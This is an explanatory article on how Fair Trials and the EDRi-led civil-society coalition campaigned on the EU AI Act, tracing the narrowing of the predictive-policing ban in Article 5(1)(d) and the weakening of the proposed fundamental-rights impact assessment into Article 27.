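# Fair Trials and the EDRi-led civil-society coalition on the EU AI Act

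## How the coalition worked and what Fair Trials brought to it

Fair Trials is an international non-governmental organisation that campaigns for fairness in criminal justice. From 2021 it worked with many other groups to change the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which the European Commission proposed that April. The EU adopted the law in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of 44 organisations according to its *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), coordinated the effort. The groups are usually called a coalition, but they never had a fixed membership, and authors and signatories changed from one joint text to the next.

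Fair Trials began working on the AI Act because of predictive policing, the use of data and software to forecast crime. Some systems score individuals on how likely they are to offend. Others identify the streets or districts where crime is likely in a given period. *Human rights and algorithmic impact assessment for predictive policing* describes this place-based kind as the more common and names New York, Chicago and Los Angeles among the cities using such tools.

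### The proposal and the procedure

The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. The first was prohibited practices, a short list of uses that Article 5 banned outright. The second was high-risk systems, which an annex listed under eight headings; these remained legal but carried extra duties. The third was systems that might manipulate people, which carried disclosure duties, and the fourth was everything else. Most of the duties fell on the provider, the company or body that develops a system. Far fewer fell on the deployer (called the "user" in the 2021 text), which puts the system to use, as a police force might. The coalition thought this was a basic mistake, because much of the danger depends on where and on whom a system is used, and a provider cannot know that in advance.

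The Commission proposes a law of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each settle their own amendments. In Parliament, two lead members, called rapporteurs, wrote a draft report on the AI Act for the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, and published it on 20 April 2022. The committees voted in May 2023 and the full Parliament in June (Computer Weekly, *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre*). Negotiators from the three institutions then met behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to agree a single text. Outsiders can follow the parliamentary stages amendment by amendment, but they mostly have to guess what happens in trilogue.

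### From a shared draft to letters

The coalition fitted its work to this calendar, as its statement of 30 November 2021 shows most clearly. Ten organisations wrote the statement: EDRi, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, PICUM (a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants) and ANEC (which represents consumers when technical standards are set). They then circulated it for signature.

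One circulated draft of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* survives. It is marked "not for circulation" and has an "[X]" in place of the number of signatories, a link to EDRi's sign-up form and nineteen early names. It also has 42 margin notes in French from the Belgian Disability Forum, which was deciding whether to sign. One reviewer objected to a partial list of vulnerable groups and wanted "at the minimum" added after references to EU accessibility law. The published statement has a fuller list that includes disability, and has "at a minimum" in one of the two places. The Belgian notes may have prompted these changes, or the European Disability Forum may have wanted them anyway. Signatories could influence smaller points, but the clause on crime prediction was published exactly as drafted, and the drafting group had settled that demand before most signatories saw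 it.

The published text, in Amnesty International's copy of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), sets out nine goals:

1. a flexible approach to risk, with every category open to updating;
2. prohibitions on all systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights;
3. duties for deployers of high-risk systems, including a fundamental-rights impact assessment before use;
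4. public information about which systems are in use, where and by whom;
5. rights and redress for affected people;
6. accessibility for persons with disabilities;
7. disclosure of energy and resource use;
8. limits on what private standards bodies may decide;
9. an Act "that works for everyone", a heading for the remaining gaps, among them the exemption for large EU databases and the 1 to 25 posts per country that the Commission foresaw for enforcement.

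In a closing note, the signatories called the statement their baseline agreement and reserved the right to ask for more. They also used it selectively. When Fair Trials announced the statement on its own site, it put prohibitions first and left out accessibility, sustainability and standards.

The number of signatories differs between copies of the statement, mostly because organisations kept signing. Amnesty International's web version of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* gives 114, while AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* has 115 numbered names. Amnesty's longer copy also gives 114 in its opening paragraph but lists 120, adding five names to AlgorithmWatch's list, including Human Rights Watch. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) has a headline figure of EDRi and 119 others but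 lists 124, four more than Amnesty's longer copy. By May 2022 the coalition was using 123. It may have reached that figure by leaving out the last name on EDRi's list, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, which appears out of alphabetical order. ANEC, one of the ten drafters, is not listed as a signatory in any of these copies.

Next the coalition turned its goals into legal wording. Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* lists fourteen papers of proposed amendments from May 2022, each with a lead organisation or a small team. A member of Parliament who agreed with the coalition on emotion recognition, for instance, could take ready-made text from the relevant paper.

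A public assessment followed on 4 May 2022, two weeks after Parliament's draft report. European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act draft* (2022) names nine organisations behind it: eight of the ten drafters and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). In Fair Trials' copy, *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), the groups assessed the rapporteurs' work against each of the nine goals in order, citing amendments by number. They welcomed a wider power to add new headings to the high-risk list but found nothing on accessibility or environmental disclosure. They urged the other members of Parliament, their intended readers, to be bolder than the rapporteurs.

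The coalition then wrote letters timed to votes and negotiations. Before the committee vote, the drafting group, which by then had fourteen members, wrote EDRi's *European Parliament* (2023), a two-page list of demands with 76 numbered signatories, including Fair Trials twice. Before the plenary vote in June, European Civic Forum (2023) gave its members a campaign sheet that asked them to tag their MEPs on Twitter between 9 and 13 June, using posts EDRi had prepared, and to write to them by 12 June from a template. Some 150 organisations signed a new statement when the trilogue opened. Only twelve signed an October letter, republished by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023), which addressed the two rapporteurs by name before a negotiating session on the 24th. Fair Trials signed EDRi's last appeal, *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), on 8 December.

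### Who did what

Sarah Chander led the work for EDRi, where she was senior policy adviser. According to *Sarah Chander*, a biographical note from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), she coordinated a coalition of 150 organisations. Most of them lent their names and some lent their networks, but far fewer people did the daily work. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, given for EDRi's twentieth anniversary, Chander described those working on the Act as "a small group of people but pretty mighty".

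The amendment papers show most clearly how the coalition divided the work. EDRi led or co-wrote eight of the fourteen and Access Now six, mostly on biometrics and on the risk categories. AlgorithmWatch led two. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties and state power in Europe, co-wrote the paper on migration and borders with four others. Fair Trials led one paper, on predictive policing, jointly with EDRi. EDRi alone led the papers on impact assessments and on redress. Of the three joint demands that mattered most for people facing police and courts, Fair Trials therefore helped lead the work on predictive policing and was one of several groups supporting the other two.

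Amnesty International's part grew over time. It signed in November 2021, but it is not among the 45 names on Statewatch's copy of a separate statement on policing that Fair Trials and EDRi coordinated in March 2022, *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*. A year later Amnesty was in the drafting group. Fair Trials' role shrank, at least on paper. In April 2024 the coalition assessed the final law, demand by demand, in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Eleven people from nine organisations are named as contributors, none of them from Fair Trials. The contributors thanked all organisations in the coalition, the "AI core group", and in particular Chander, who was by then at the Equinox racial-justice initiative.

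| Joint text | Fair Trials | Access Now | Amnesty | Statewatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, November 2021 | drafter | drafter | signatory | signatory |
| Policing statement, March 2022 | coordinator, with EDRi | signatory | absent | signatory |
| Assessment, May 2022 | co-publisher | co-publisher | not named | not named |
| Letter to Parliament, April 2023 | drafter | drafter | drafter | absent |
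| Assessment, April 2024 | not named | two contributors | contributor | not named |

Fair Trials seems to have stepped back from the joint texts once the law was settled. In Amnesty International's *EU*, nine groups, including EDRi and Access Now, asked lawmakers in 2026 to reject the amendments to the Act, and Fair Trials was not among them. Its absence from the list is weak evidence about what it thought or did behind the scenes, and it kept up its own work on police use of AI.

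### "Automating Injustice"

Fair Trials brought daily experience of criminal procedure, which a digital-rights network lacked. It drew on that experience in *Automating Injustice*, which it published in September 2021, two months before the joint statement. Fair Trials wanted to document how European police, prosecutors, courts and probation services use AI and simpler automated tools, and to persuade EU lawmakers to act before such tools spread further. The report presents thirteen case studies from the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ukraine and the United Kingdom: six on scoring individuals, three on forecasting where crime will occur, one on prosecution and three on sentencing, probation or release.

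One tool Fair Trials examined is ProKid, which Dutch police have used since 2011 to estimate the risk that children will commit violent or property offences. Its developers worked from records on 31,769 children aged 12 to 18 whom the police had registered in 2007 as suspects, victims or witnesses. The software uses reports of contact with police, officers' observations, home addresses and information about parents and others in the household to place each child in one of four colour-coded groups. Fair Trials pointed out that ProKid forecasts whether police will register a child in connection with a crime, not whether the child will commit one. If officers watch some families or districts more closely, registrations there will rise, and so will the scores.

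Fair Trials drew three main findings from cases like this. First, decisions based on police data repeat past discrimination, so Black people, Roma and other minorities again face the most surveillance and detention. Second, acting against someone because of a forecast undermines the presumption of innocence, since the penalty, such as a search, an arrest or a refusal of welfare, comes before any offence. Third, technical complexity or trade secrecy stops people from contesting a system's output. Fair Trials concluded that predictive and profiling systems in criminal justice needed a complete ban, and that all other AI in that field needed strict safeguards, such as independent testing for bias, notice to the person concerned and a clear way to bring a challenge.

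Fair Trials openly chose its cases partly for the harm they illustrate. Its report is therefore good evidence that such systems existed in several European countries and of how they worked, but it cannot show how typical they were or how often a score changed an outcome.

### Did criminal-justice groups set the agenda?

The movement was already concerned with policing, as well as privacy and data, before Fair Trials published "Automating Injustice". *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), which drew on a consultation with 28 organisations, dealt with collective harms and with uses of AI that the law should forbid. In September 2020, EDRi called for red lines around AI in essential public services and included policing and migration control under that heading (EDRi, 2020). In January 2021, it coordinated a letter from 61 organisations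 that expressly addressed predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice (Statewatch, 2021). Most of this work came a year or so before "Automating Injustice".

The coalition's concern about predictive policing also had sources other than Fair Trials. Predictive policing was one of four focus areas in FRA (2020), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) had published on data-driven policing in 2019, and when the coalition assessed Parliament's draft report in 2022, it linked to work on the subject by both ENAR and Fair Trials. From late 2020 EDRi was also meeting with more than 25 human-rights and social-justice groups, as described in EDRi's *Building a coalition for Digital Dignity*. Predictive policing was among the first topics, and in 2021 the groups held four workshops on the AI Act. In the anniversary interview, Chander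 said the bans on predictive policing and on AI in migration ranked so high for her because they would prevent harm to racialised people. That reasoning comes more from anti-racist organising, where she had her own background, than from defence lawyers.

Influence may even have run the other way, from EDRi and its allies to Fair Trials. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, an earlier Fair Trials policy paper, mostly argued for regulation. It proposed rules on design, testing and disclosure, would have excluded systems that could not meet the standards, and accepted that well-regulated AI might help expose bad decisions. By September 2021, Fair Trials held that only a full prohibition would be enough. EDRi and its allies had been talking about prohibitions for more than a year by then. This sequence does not prove that they persuaded Fair Trials,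 whose own case studies could have changed its position, but it is evidence against the idea that Fair Trials taught them to ask for a ban.

In the same policy paper, though, Fair Trials complained that debate about AI and human rights had centred on data protection, privacy and ethics, with little on the right to a fair trial. This complaint helps show what Fair Trials did add. The November 2021 statement called for a ban on crime prediction but never mentioned the presumption of innocence. Four months later, the policing statement that Fair Trials coordinated with EDRi made the presumption of innocence a central ground for the ban. The signatories argued that forecasts should never justify an arrest, let alone serve as evidence, and that predictive systems move decisions about people's liberty from judges to administrators. They also asked that people be able to challenge AI "via criminal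 procedure", in the case against them, where a remedy can still affect their liberty. The November statement had proposed complaints to supervisory authorities and a general right to a remedy.

The supporters changed as well. Computer Weekly counted 38 organisations behind the March statement at first, and the list later reached 45. At least fourteen of the 45 had not signed in November. Two of these were professional bodies, the European Criminal Bar Association and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, so lawmakers who might discount a digital-rights campaign now faced the same demand from lawyers' associations. Others, such as the Italian group Antigone and the Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, came from the wider human-rights field.

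The coalition also kept using the argument after Fair Trials' visible role ended. The presumption of innocence appears in the May 2022 assessment, where the groups extended it to whole neighbourhoods under place-based policing; in the opening paragraph of the April 2023 letter; and in the April 2024 assessment, which nobody from Fair Trials put their name to. The texts alone cannot show whether other lawyers in the coalition would have made the argument without Fair Trials, but the timing, the joint authorship and the new signatories suggest that Fair Trials was the main source of the fair-trial argument, though the demand itself was older.

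### The other camp, and the money

The coalition did not speak for all of civil society. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, analysed policy and campaign documents and found two groups of organisations in Brussels. Established digital-rights organisations treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue in the AI Act, while newer organisations that work only on AI pressed for measures against existential risk, the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Fenner traces the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors. Fair Trials belongs to neither group, but its demands clearly aligned with those of the digital-rights organisations. The division was not strict, since the Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on extreme risks from advanced AI, also signed the November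 2021 statement, which called for a ban on crime prediction and set out nine rights-based goals.

The coalition's joint texts name no funder and give no budget. The nearest visible source of money is the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund whose grantees include Amnesty's technology programme. The fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023) set out what groups would need once the law was in force, including people able to bring strategic lawsuits and collective claims for redress. In 2024 the fund published *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a guide to enforcement by Iwańska, Skoric and three colleagues at ECNL, who thanked members of the EDRi-led coalition for their help. EDRi also had joint projects with another funder, the Digital Freedom Fund, alongside its work with anti-racist and social-justice groups. It is unclear how much of these funders' money paid for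 work on the AI Act, or whether any of it reached Fair Trials.

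## The call to ban predictive policing

In March 2022, Fair Trials and EDRi called on the EU to add predictive policing to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Their joint statement, which Statewatch published in full, used the term broadly to cover any system that police or courts use to profile individuals, groups or places, predict crime or assess the risk of offending. The signatories said the effects ranged from surveillance and street searches to arrest, sentencing and probation, and extended outside criminal justice to refusals of welfare. Their ban would have stopped police from using crime maps to plan patrols and judges from consulting risk scores before ordering detention.

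The list of supporters kept growing. Fair Trials' launch page, *AI Act*, has 52 names, compared with 45 in Statewatch's copy. The additional names include Amnesty's technology programme.

### The arguments for a full ban

The signatories raised the same three objections as "Automating Injustice": that predictive policing discriminates, undermines the presumption of innocence and lacks scrutiny. They said discrimination in policing was "so fundamental and ingrained" that every predictive policing system would reinforce it.

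Fair Trials, EDRi and five other groups then went further in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, the coalition's paper on predictive policing, arguing that "no number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition", would protect people from these harms.

The three arguments do not support that claim equally. Lawmakers could make police disclose their systems and notify the people they score, so lack of scrutiny is as much a reason to regulate as to ban. The discrimination argument supports a ban only if no system can be fixed, and Fair Trials cannot establish that with case studies it chose partly for the harm they illustrate. The presumption of innocence is the most serious objection because even an accurate forecast does not prove guilt. But this objection applies to some uses more than others. A parole board deals with people who have already been convicted, and it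 has to judge their risk of reoffending with or without software. A crime map does not identify any individual as a suspect, although the coalition argued that it puts whole neighbourhoods under suspicion.

### The case for the tools

Spain, which already used predictive software, told other governments in October 2023 that the software was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", according to internal minutes quoted by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The European Commission also briefly described the benefits in its February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It wrote that forces with few resources can work more efficiently and can act before a crime happens. In the same paragraph, it warned that historical data may entrench bias and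 that a model can miss important facts about a person.

A better argument against the ban than efficiency is that officers without software still decide whom to watch and where to patrol, and their habits may be just as discriminatory. Researchers can also test a model more easily than an officer's hunch. Fair Trials itself once accepted that well-regulated AI might help expose bad decisions.

The Commission gave OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending, as its example of a useful tool. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

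Both sides can use this case. Investigators found the faults, so oversight can work, but they found them only after the service had scored people on a very large scale. The error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often probation officers make mistakes without the tool. The public exchange contained little evidence on whether predictive tools reduce crime. Spain's quoted remark came with no figures, and the coalition's open letter of December 2023 called the tools ineffective without citing a study.

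On these arguments, the case for an outright ban is strongest for scoring people who are not suspected of a crime. It is weaker for maps that predict where crime will happen and for decisions about convicted offenders, where much depends on how well safeguards work in practice.

### Four versions of the text

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed four prohibited practices, as Computer Weekly noted, and crime prediction was not one of them. Instead, the proposal's high-risk annex covered police systems for "individual risk assessments" and for predicting offences from profiles of people.

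In April 2022 Parliament's two rapporteurs, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed moving part of this into Article 5. Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* describes a ban on "individualised risk assessments", on the ground that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence". Access Now welcomed the ban that day in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, but objected that it left out predictions about locations and groups. Two weeks later the coalition was a little more cautious, writing in its joint assessment, which Fair Trials also published, that the ban would "arguably" not cover place-based systems.

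Parliament's committees adopted a broader clause in May 2023, which Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing* reproduces. The clause covered "risk assessments of natural persons or groups thereof" and systems for "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence" of an offence, if they were based on profiling, on personality traits and characteristics, "including the person's location", or on past criminal behaviour. The full Parliament approved the same wording in June, according to Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*.

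The final Article 5(1)(d) is much narrower. It bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence when the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on "their personality traits and characteristics". The wording no longer mentions groups, location or past criminal behaviour. It also exempts systems that support a "human assessment" of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked" to criminal activity.

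The word "solely" matters most, because police systems usually combine several kinds of information and a developer could try to escape the ban by adding one more. The Commission's guidelines say that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. Facts that police have already established about a crime are the clearest example, but the Commission allowed for others and said that each would need its own assessment.

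The exception for human assessment applies only when evidence already connects the person to a crime and the software only helps a human weigh that evidence. Having an officer review the output is not enough. In the typical case, according to the Commission, police already have a reasonable suspicion. People often describe the exception too loosely. Maggiore and colleagues, for instance, write that the law allows predictive systems as long as there is human oversight.

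Some of the Commission's examples stretch this condition. In one, a judge deciding on pre-trial detention consults a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. The Commission treats this as outside the ban. The facts in the case concern the offence charged, but the tool predicts a different offence that has not happened. The March 2022 signatories wanted to ban this kind of use.

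### A list of people and a map of places

Amsterdam's Top 600 shows what the changes in wording meant. Since 2011 the city has kept a list of about 600 people whom the authorities expect to commit robberies, burglaries and serious assaults. They select people mainly on their record of arrests and convictions. Those listed get closer police attention and offers of help. The contrasting case is a system, such as the Dutch police's CAS, that uses past crime reports to mark streets where burglaries are likely. The table assumes that both run on software that counts as AI under the Act.

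| Text | What it would ban | List such as the Top 600 | Map of likely crime areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Nothing on crime prediction | Legal, high-risk | Legal |
| Draft report, April 2022 | Individual risk assessments | Banned | Probably legal |
| Parliament, May and June 2023 | Risk assessments and crime predictions from profiles, location or past offending | Banned | Uncertain |
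| Final law, 2024 | Individual risk assessments based solely on profiling or personality | Uncertain, probably legal | Legal |

Parliament's text is hard to apply to crime maps. It covered only predictions that drew on information about people, although "predicting the occurrence" of an offence sounds like mapping. A map built from last year's burglary reports doesn't profile anyone, so a court could have applied the ban to it only by treating crime statistics as the "past criminal behaviour" of groups. The coalition may have read the clause that way, since it later cited it beside its demand for a ban that included "locations or areas".

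Under the final law, the map is legal, but the legality of the list is less clear. EU data-protection law defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behaviour. Read literally, that definition covers software that ranks people by their criminal records. On that reading, if the software does nothing else, the list is based solely on profiling and is illegal. The Commission's reading suggests that the list is legal. Convictions are objective and verifiable facts, and the Commission treats past offences that way in an example about early release from prison. Lawmakers also dropped Parliament's reference to past criminal behaviour. A court would therefore probably allow a list based on convictions. It might be less willing to accept one based on arrests, because an arrest shows only that police suspected someone.

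The real Top 600 might fall outside the Act altogether, since officials can apply its selection criteria without AI. The coalition warned about this kind of gap in EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart* in January 2025, writing that a developer could rebuild an AI system as a set of fixed rules and keep both its function and its risks.

### Pressure during the trilogue

During negotiations in September 2023, the coalition published Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a statement on police technology with 115 signatories, including Fair Trials. They asked for a ban on all predictive systems in criminal justice, whether aimed at individuals, groups or areas. The coalition also sought other bans, above all on facial recognition in public places. The December letter, from 60 organisations and 26 experts, was more defensive. Its signatories accused member states of trying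 to legalise "most forms of predictive policing" and urged Parliament's negotiators to reject any deal on those terms.

Maggiore and colleagues at the journalism group Investigate Europe later showed that the accusation had a basis. They analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors and spoke to people present at the negotiations. Spain, which used predictive policing itself, defended the technology in October 2023, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council and ran the Council's side of the talks. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also spoke against a complete ban the following month. According to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, the European Clearing Board, a little-known body of national police officials, also lobbied extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards.

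The final session began on 6 December. One official told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks. The published accounts do not reveal who proposed the word "solely" or what Parliament received in return.

The day after the deal, EDRi wrote in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the ban missed most predictive policing systems. Fair Trials called the ban "a small victory" in *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*. It added that an early compromise text from the Council would not have banned any system then in use in Europe.

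### The national-security exemption

A system that meets every condition of the ban can still be legal if a state uses it only for national security, because Article 2(3) exempts such systems from the whole Act, whoever operates them. France pressed hardest for this exemption. In November 2022 its representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", and eight more governments later backed the French position. The coalition had asked negotiators to reject the exemption entirely.

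In one of the Commission's examples of a banned system, a law enforcement authority uses people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status to predict who will commit crimes such as terrorism. The ban would not apply if an intelligence service ran the same software purely for national security. A system that serves both purposes must comply with the Act, according to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles). But as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Commission did not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins, and in counter-terrorism the two overlap.

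Other laws still limit what states can do. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's Court of Justice interprets national-security exceptions very narrowly and that it expects states to justify them. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions also protect people's rights.

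A less familiar gap is in the recitals of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, which release Denmark, and in some circumstances Ireland, from the ban on using these systems. Both countries have opt-outs in police and criminal-justice matters, and the text's rules on risk assessments for law enforcement rest on the EU's data-protection powers.

### The ban in force

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Days earlier, the European Commission had still not published its guidelines, and Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Euronews (2025), "If a prohibition contains exceptions, it is not a prohibition anymore." The guidelines came out on 4 February. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

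In its January letter, which Fair Trials did not sign, the coalition had accepted that the ban excluded predictions about places, and asked for a broad reading of the rest. Its most specific request was for the Commission to reject a possible argument by ProKid's operators that ProKid predicts only police registrations, not offences. The Commission did not name ProKid, but it gave the closely similar example of a police tool that rates children's risk of "future violent and property offending" partly from the scores of their siblings, friends and parents. It wrote that such a system is "likely to fall under the prohibition".

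The coalition had asked the Commission to include predictions with administrative consequences, but the guidelines exclude administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. They also confirm that crime maps are legal. But if software adds an area's risk score to the profile of someone who lives there, the Commission treats the software as a system that assesses individuals, and the ban may apply.

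Crime maps are therefore the largest group of tools that the coalition tried and failed to get banned. Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice* (2025), which compiles research by partner organisations in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, found that police in all four countries use or have used software to predict where crime will occur. Some systems extrapolate from past crime reports, while others rate places by physical features such as street lighting, bus stops, fast-food outlets and pharmacies. The researchers also found tools that score individuals, and concluded that lawmakers should prohibit both kinds. The summary does not separate systems still running from those that police have dropped, so it is better evidence of how widely police have tried the technology than of current use. Even so, the findings contrast with what governments say openly. According to Maggiore and colleagues,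 only Spain and the Netherlands admit to predictive policing.

No regulator or court is known to have applied Article 5(1)(d) by late 2026, although a national authority could have done so without publicity. The Dutch order on OxRec followed findings about privacy, old data and possible discrimination, and did not rely on the ban.

Meanwhile, the Commission wants police to use more AI. In June 2026 it proposed a new regulation for Europol, the EU's police agency. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) warns that the regulation would let Europol collect data on people with no link to an investigation and would support the development of tools such as automated profiling.

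Many police systems outside the ban still count as high-risk. Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026) concludes that this applies to most of the data-analysis software that German police have begun to use, such as Palantir's. A system that only maps crime may not be high-risk, because the annex mostly covers assessments of people. The extra duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026).

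## The call for fundamental-rights impact assessments

Most predictive tools stayed legal, so the people they affect depend for protection mainly on the duties attached to high-risk systems. The coalition's main proposal for these duties was the fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA). Before using a high-risk system, a deployer would have to set out in writing how it might affect people's rights. Fair Trials was one of the nine organisations named on the proposal.

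### The gap in the 2021 proposal

Under the Commission's proposal, providers of most high-risk systems would check their own products against technical requirements. A police force or benefits office that bought a system would only have to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant data and monitor how the system ran. It would not have to assess how the system might affect people's rights, consult the people affected or reduce any harm.

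EDRi's paper on users' obligations gave an example of harm that a provider cannot foresee. A facial authentication system could meet every technical requirement and still, when used in a particular shopping centre, subject visitors to disproportionate surveillance and discourage them from exercising their rights. Similarly, a developer of police software can measure how often a risk score is wrong, but does not know whether officers will use the score to offer someone help or to search their home.

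EDRi also objected to letting large technology firms set the terms of public services when they may lack the expertise or motive to look for harms. It cited the Dutch interior ministry's existing human-rights assessment for algorithms as a sign that governments were willing to take on such duties. Lawmakers eventually accepted the basic argument, acknowledging in Recital 93 of the Act that risks can also "stem from how such AI systems are used" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

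### Articles 29a and 29b

The coalition proposed two new articles, 29a and 29b. Their full legal wording is in an EDRi working draft. The draft is unfinished and repeats the same placeholder text under Articles 51, 52 and 60, but the two new articles look complete. The published paper only summarises them. It mentions the assessment and its publication but not the consultation or the rule against deployment, so the coalition may have changed those parts before it sent the text to lawmakers.

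Article 29a required the deployer to define the categories of people and groups that the system was likely to affect. Under Article 29b, the deployer then had to assess eight matters:

1. the purpose of the system;
2. where and for how long it would be in use;
3. whether it complied with EU and national law, including accessibility law and the AI Act itself;
4. its likely impact on fundamental rights, including indirect effects;
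5. any specific risk to marginalised people, or of deepening inequality;
6. its effect on the environment, including energy use;
7. any other harm to the public interest;
8. the steps that would mitigate these harms, and how well they were likely to work.

During the assessment, the deployer had to notify national authorities and other interested parties, such as equality bodies, data-protection agencies, consumer agencies, employers and trade unions, and give them six weeks to respond. If one group faced a particular risk, the deployer also had to notify organisations that represented it. If the deployer could not identify adequate steps to mitigate the risks, it could not use the system. If it went ahead, it had to publish the results in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. Each new deployment required a new assessment.

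A weakness of the draft was that the deployer itself decided whether its mitigation was adequate. The outside bodies could comment but had no veto. The coalition relied on publication to expose a poor assessment. It also relied on the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which could use the findings in an investigation.

### Article 27 of the adopted Act

The Commission had not proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) describes it as a compromise that the European Parliament obtained in the negotiations. The FRIA became Article 27. The table compares the coalition's draft with the Act's registration rules and with the 2024 wording of Article 27, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Article 27*.

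| Question | Coalition's draft | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | Every deployer of a system on the high-risk annex | Public bodies, private companies delivering public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| What must they cover? | Eight matters | Six matters |
| Must they consult outsiders? | Yes, with six weeks for replies | No |
| Can a bad result stop deployment? | Yes, if the deployer finds no adequate mitigation | Article 27 does not say so |
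| What do they publish? | The results | A summary from public authorities, but nothing from police or migration authorities |
| When must they repeat it? | For each new deployment | They must update it when circumstances change, and may reuse earlier assessments in similar cases |

The first row leaves out many private deployers. A company that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but normally does not have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Article 27 also exempts systems for critical infrastructure, whoever deploys them.

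The six matters in Article 27 are the deployer's process for using the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. Oversight and complaints were not on the coalition's list, but Article 27 does not require deployers to assess whether the use is lawful, how it affects the environment or whether the planned remedies are likely to work.

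In its April 2024 assessment of the final law, the coalition welcomed the FRIA but doubted that it would prevent violations. In the last stages of the talks, according to Amnesty International's copy of the assessment, negotiators removed a requirement to involve civil society and affected people. The coalition's more basic complaint was that deployers must list risks but have no explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable, or to prevent them. They only have to plan for what to do if a risk materialises, when the harm has probably already occurred.

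Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, reads the duty more strictly and writes that deployers must use the results to prevent or mitigate risk. The Act lets providers leave some risk in a product if that risk is "acceptable", but Article 27 does not contain that word, and he concludes that a high risk to fundamental rights cannot count as acceptable. Courts could still balance one right or interest against another in the usual way.

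The wording supports the coalition on the narrower point, since nothing in Article 27 expressly requires a deployer to stop. Mantelero's conclusion depends on fundamental-rights law as a whole, and an affected person would probably have to go to court to enforce it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) is closer to the coalition's view. It notes that the central clause has deployers assess risks of harm to people, and therefore the impact on rights only indirectly.

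### The non-public register

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register it in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA. The coalition counted this as a success, because the original proposal required only providers to register. But law enforcement, migration, asylum and border authorities enter less information, in a section that the public cannot see. Journalists, lawyers and researchers therefore cannot use the database to find out whether a police force has a particular system.

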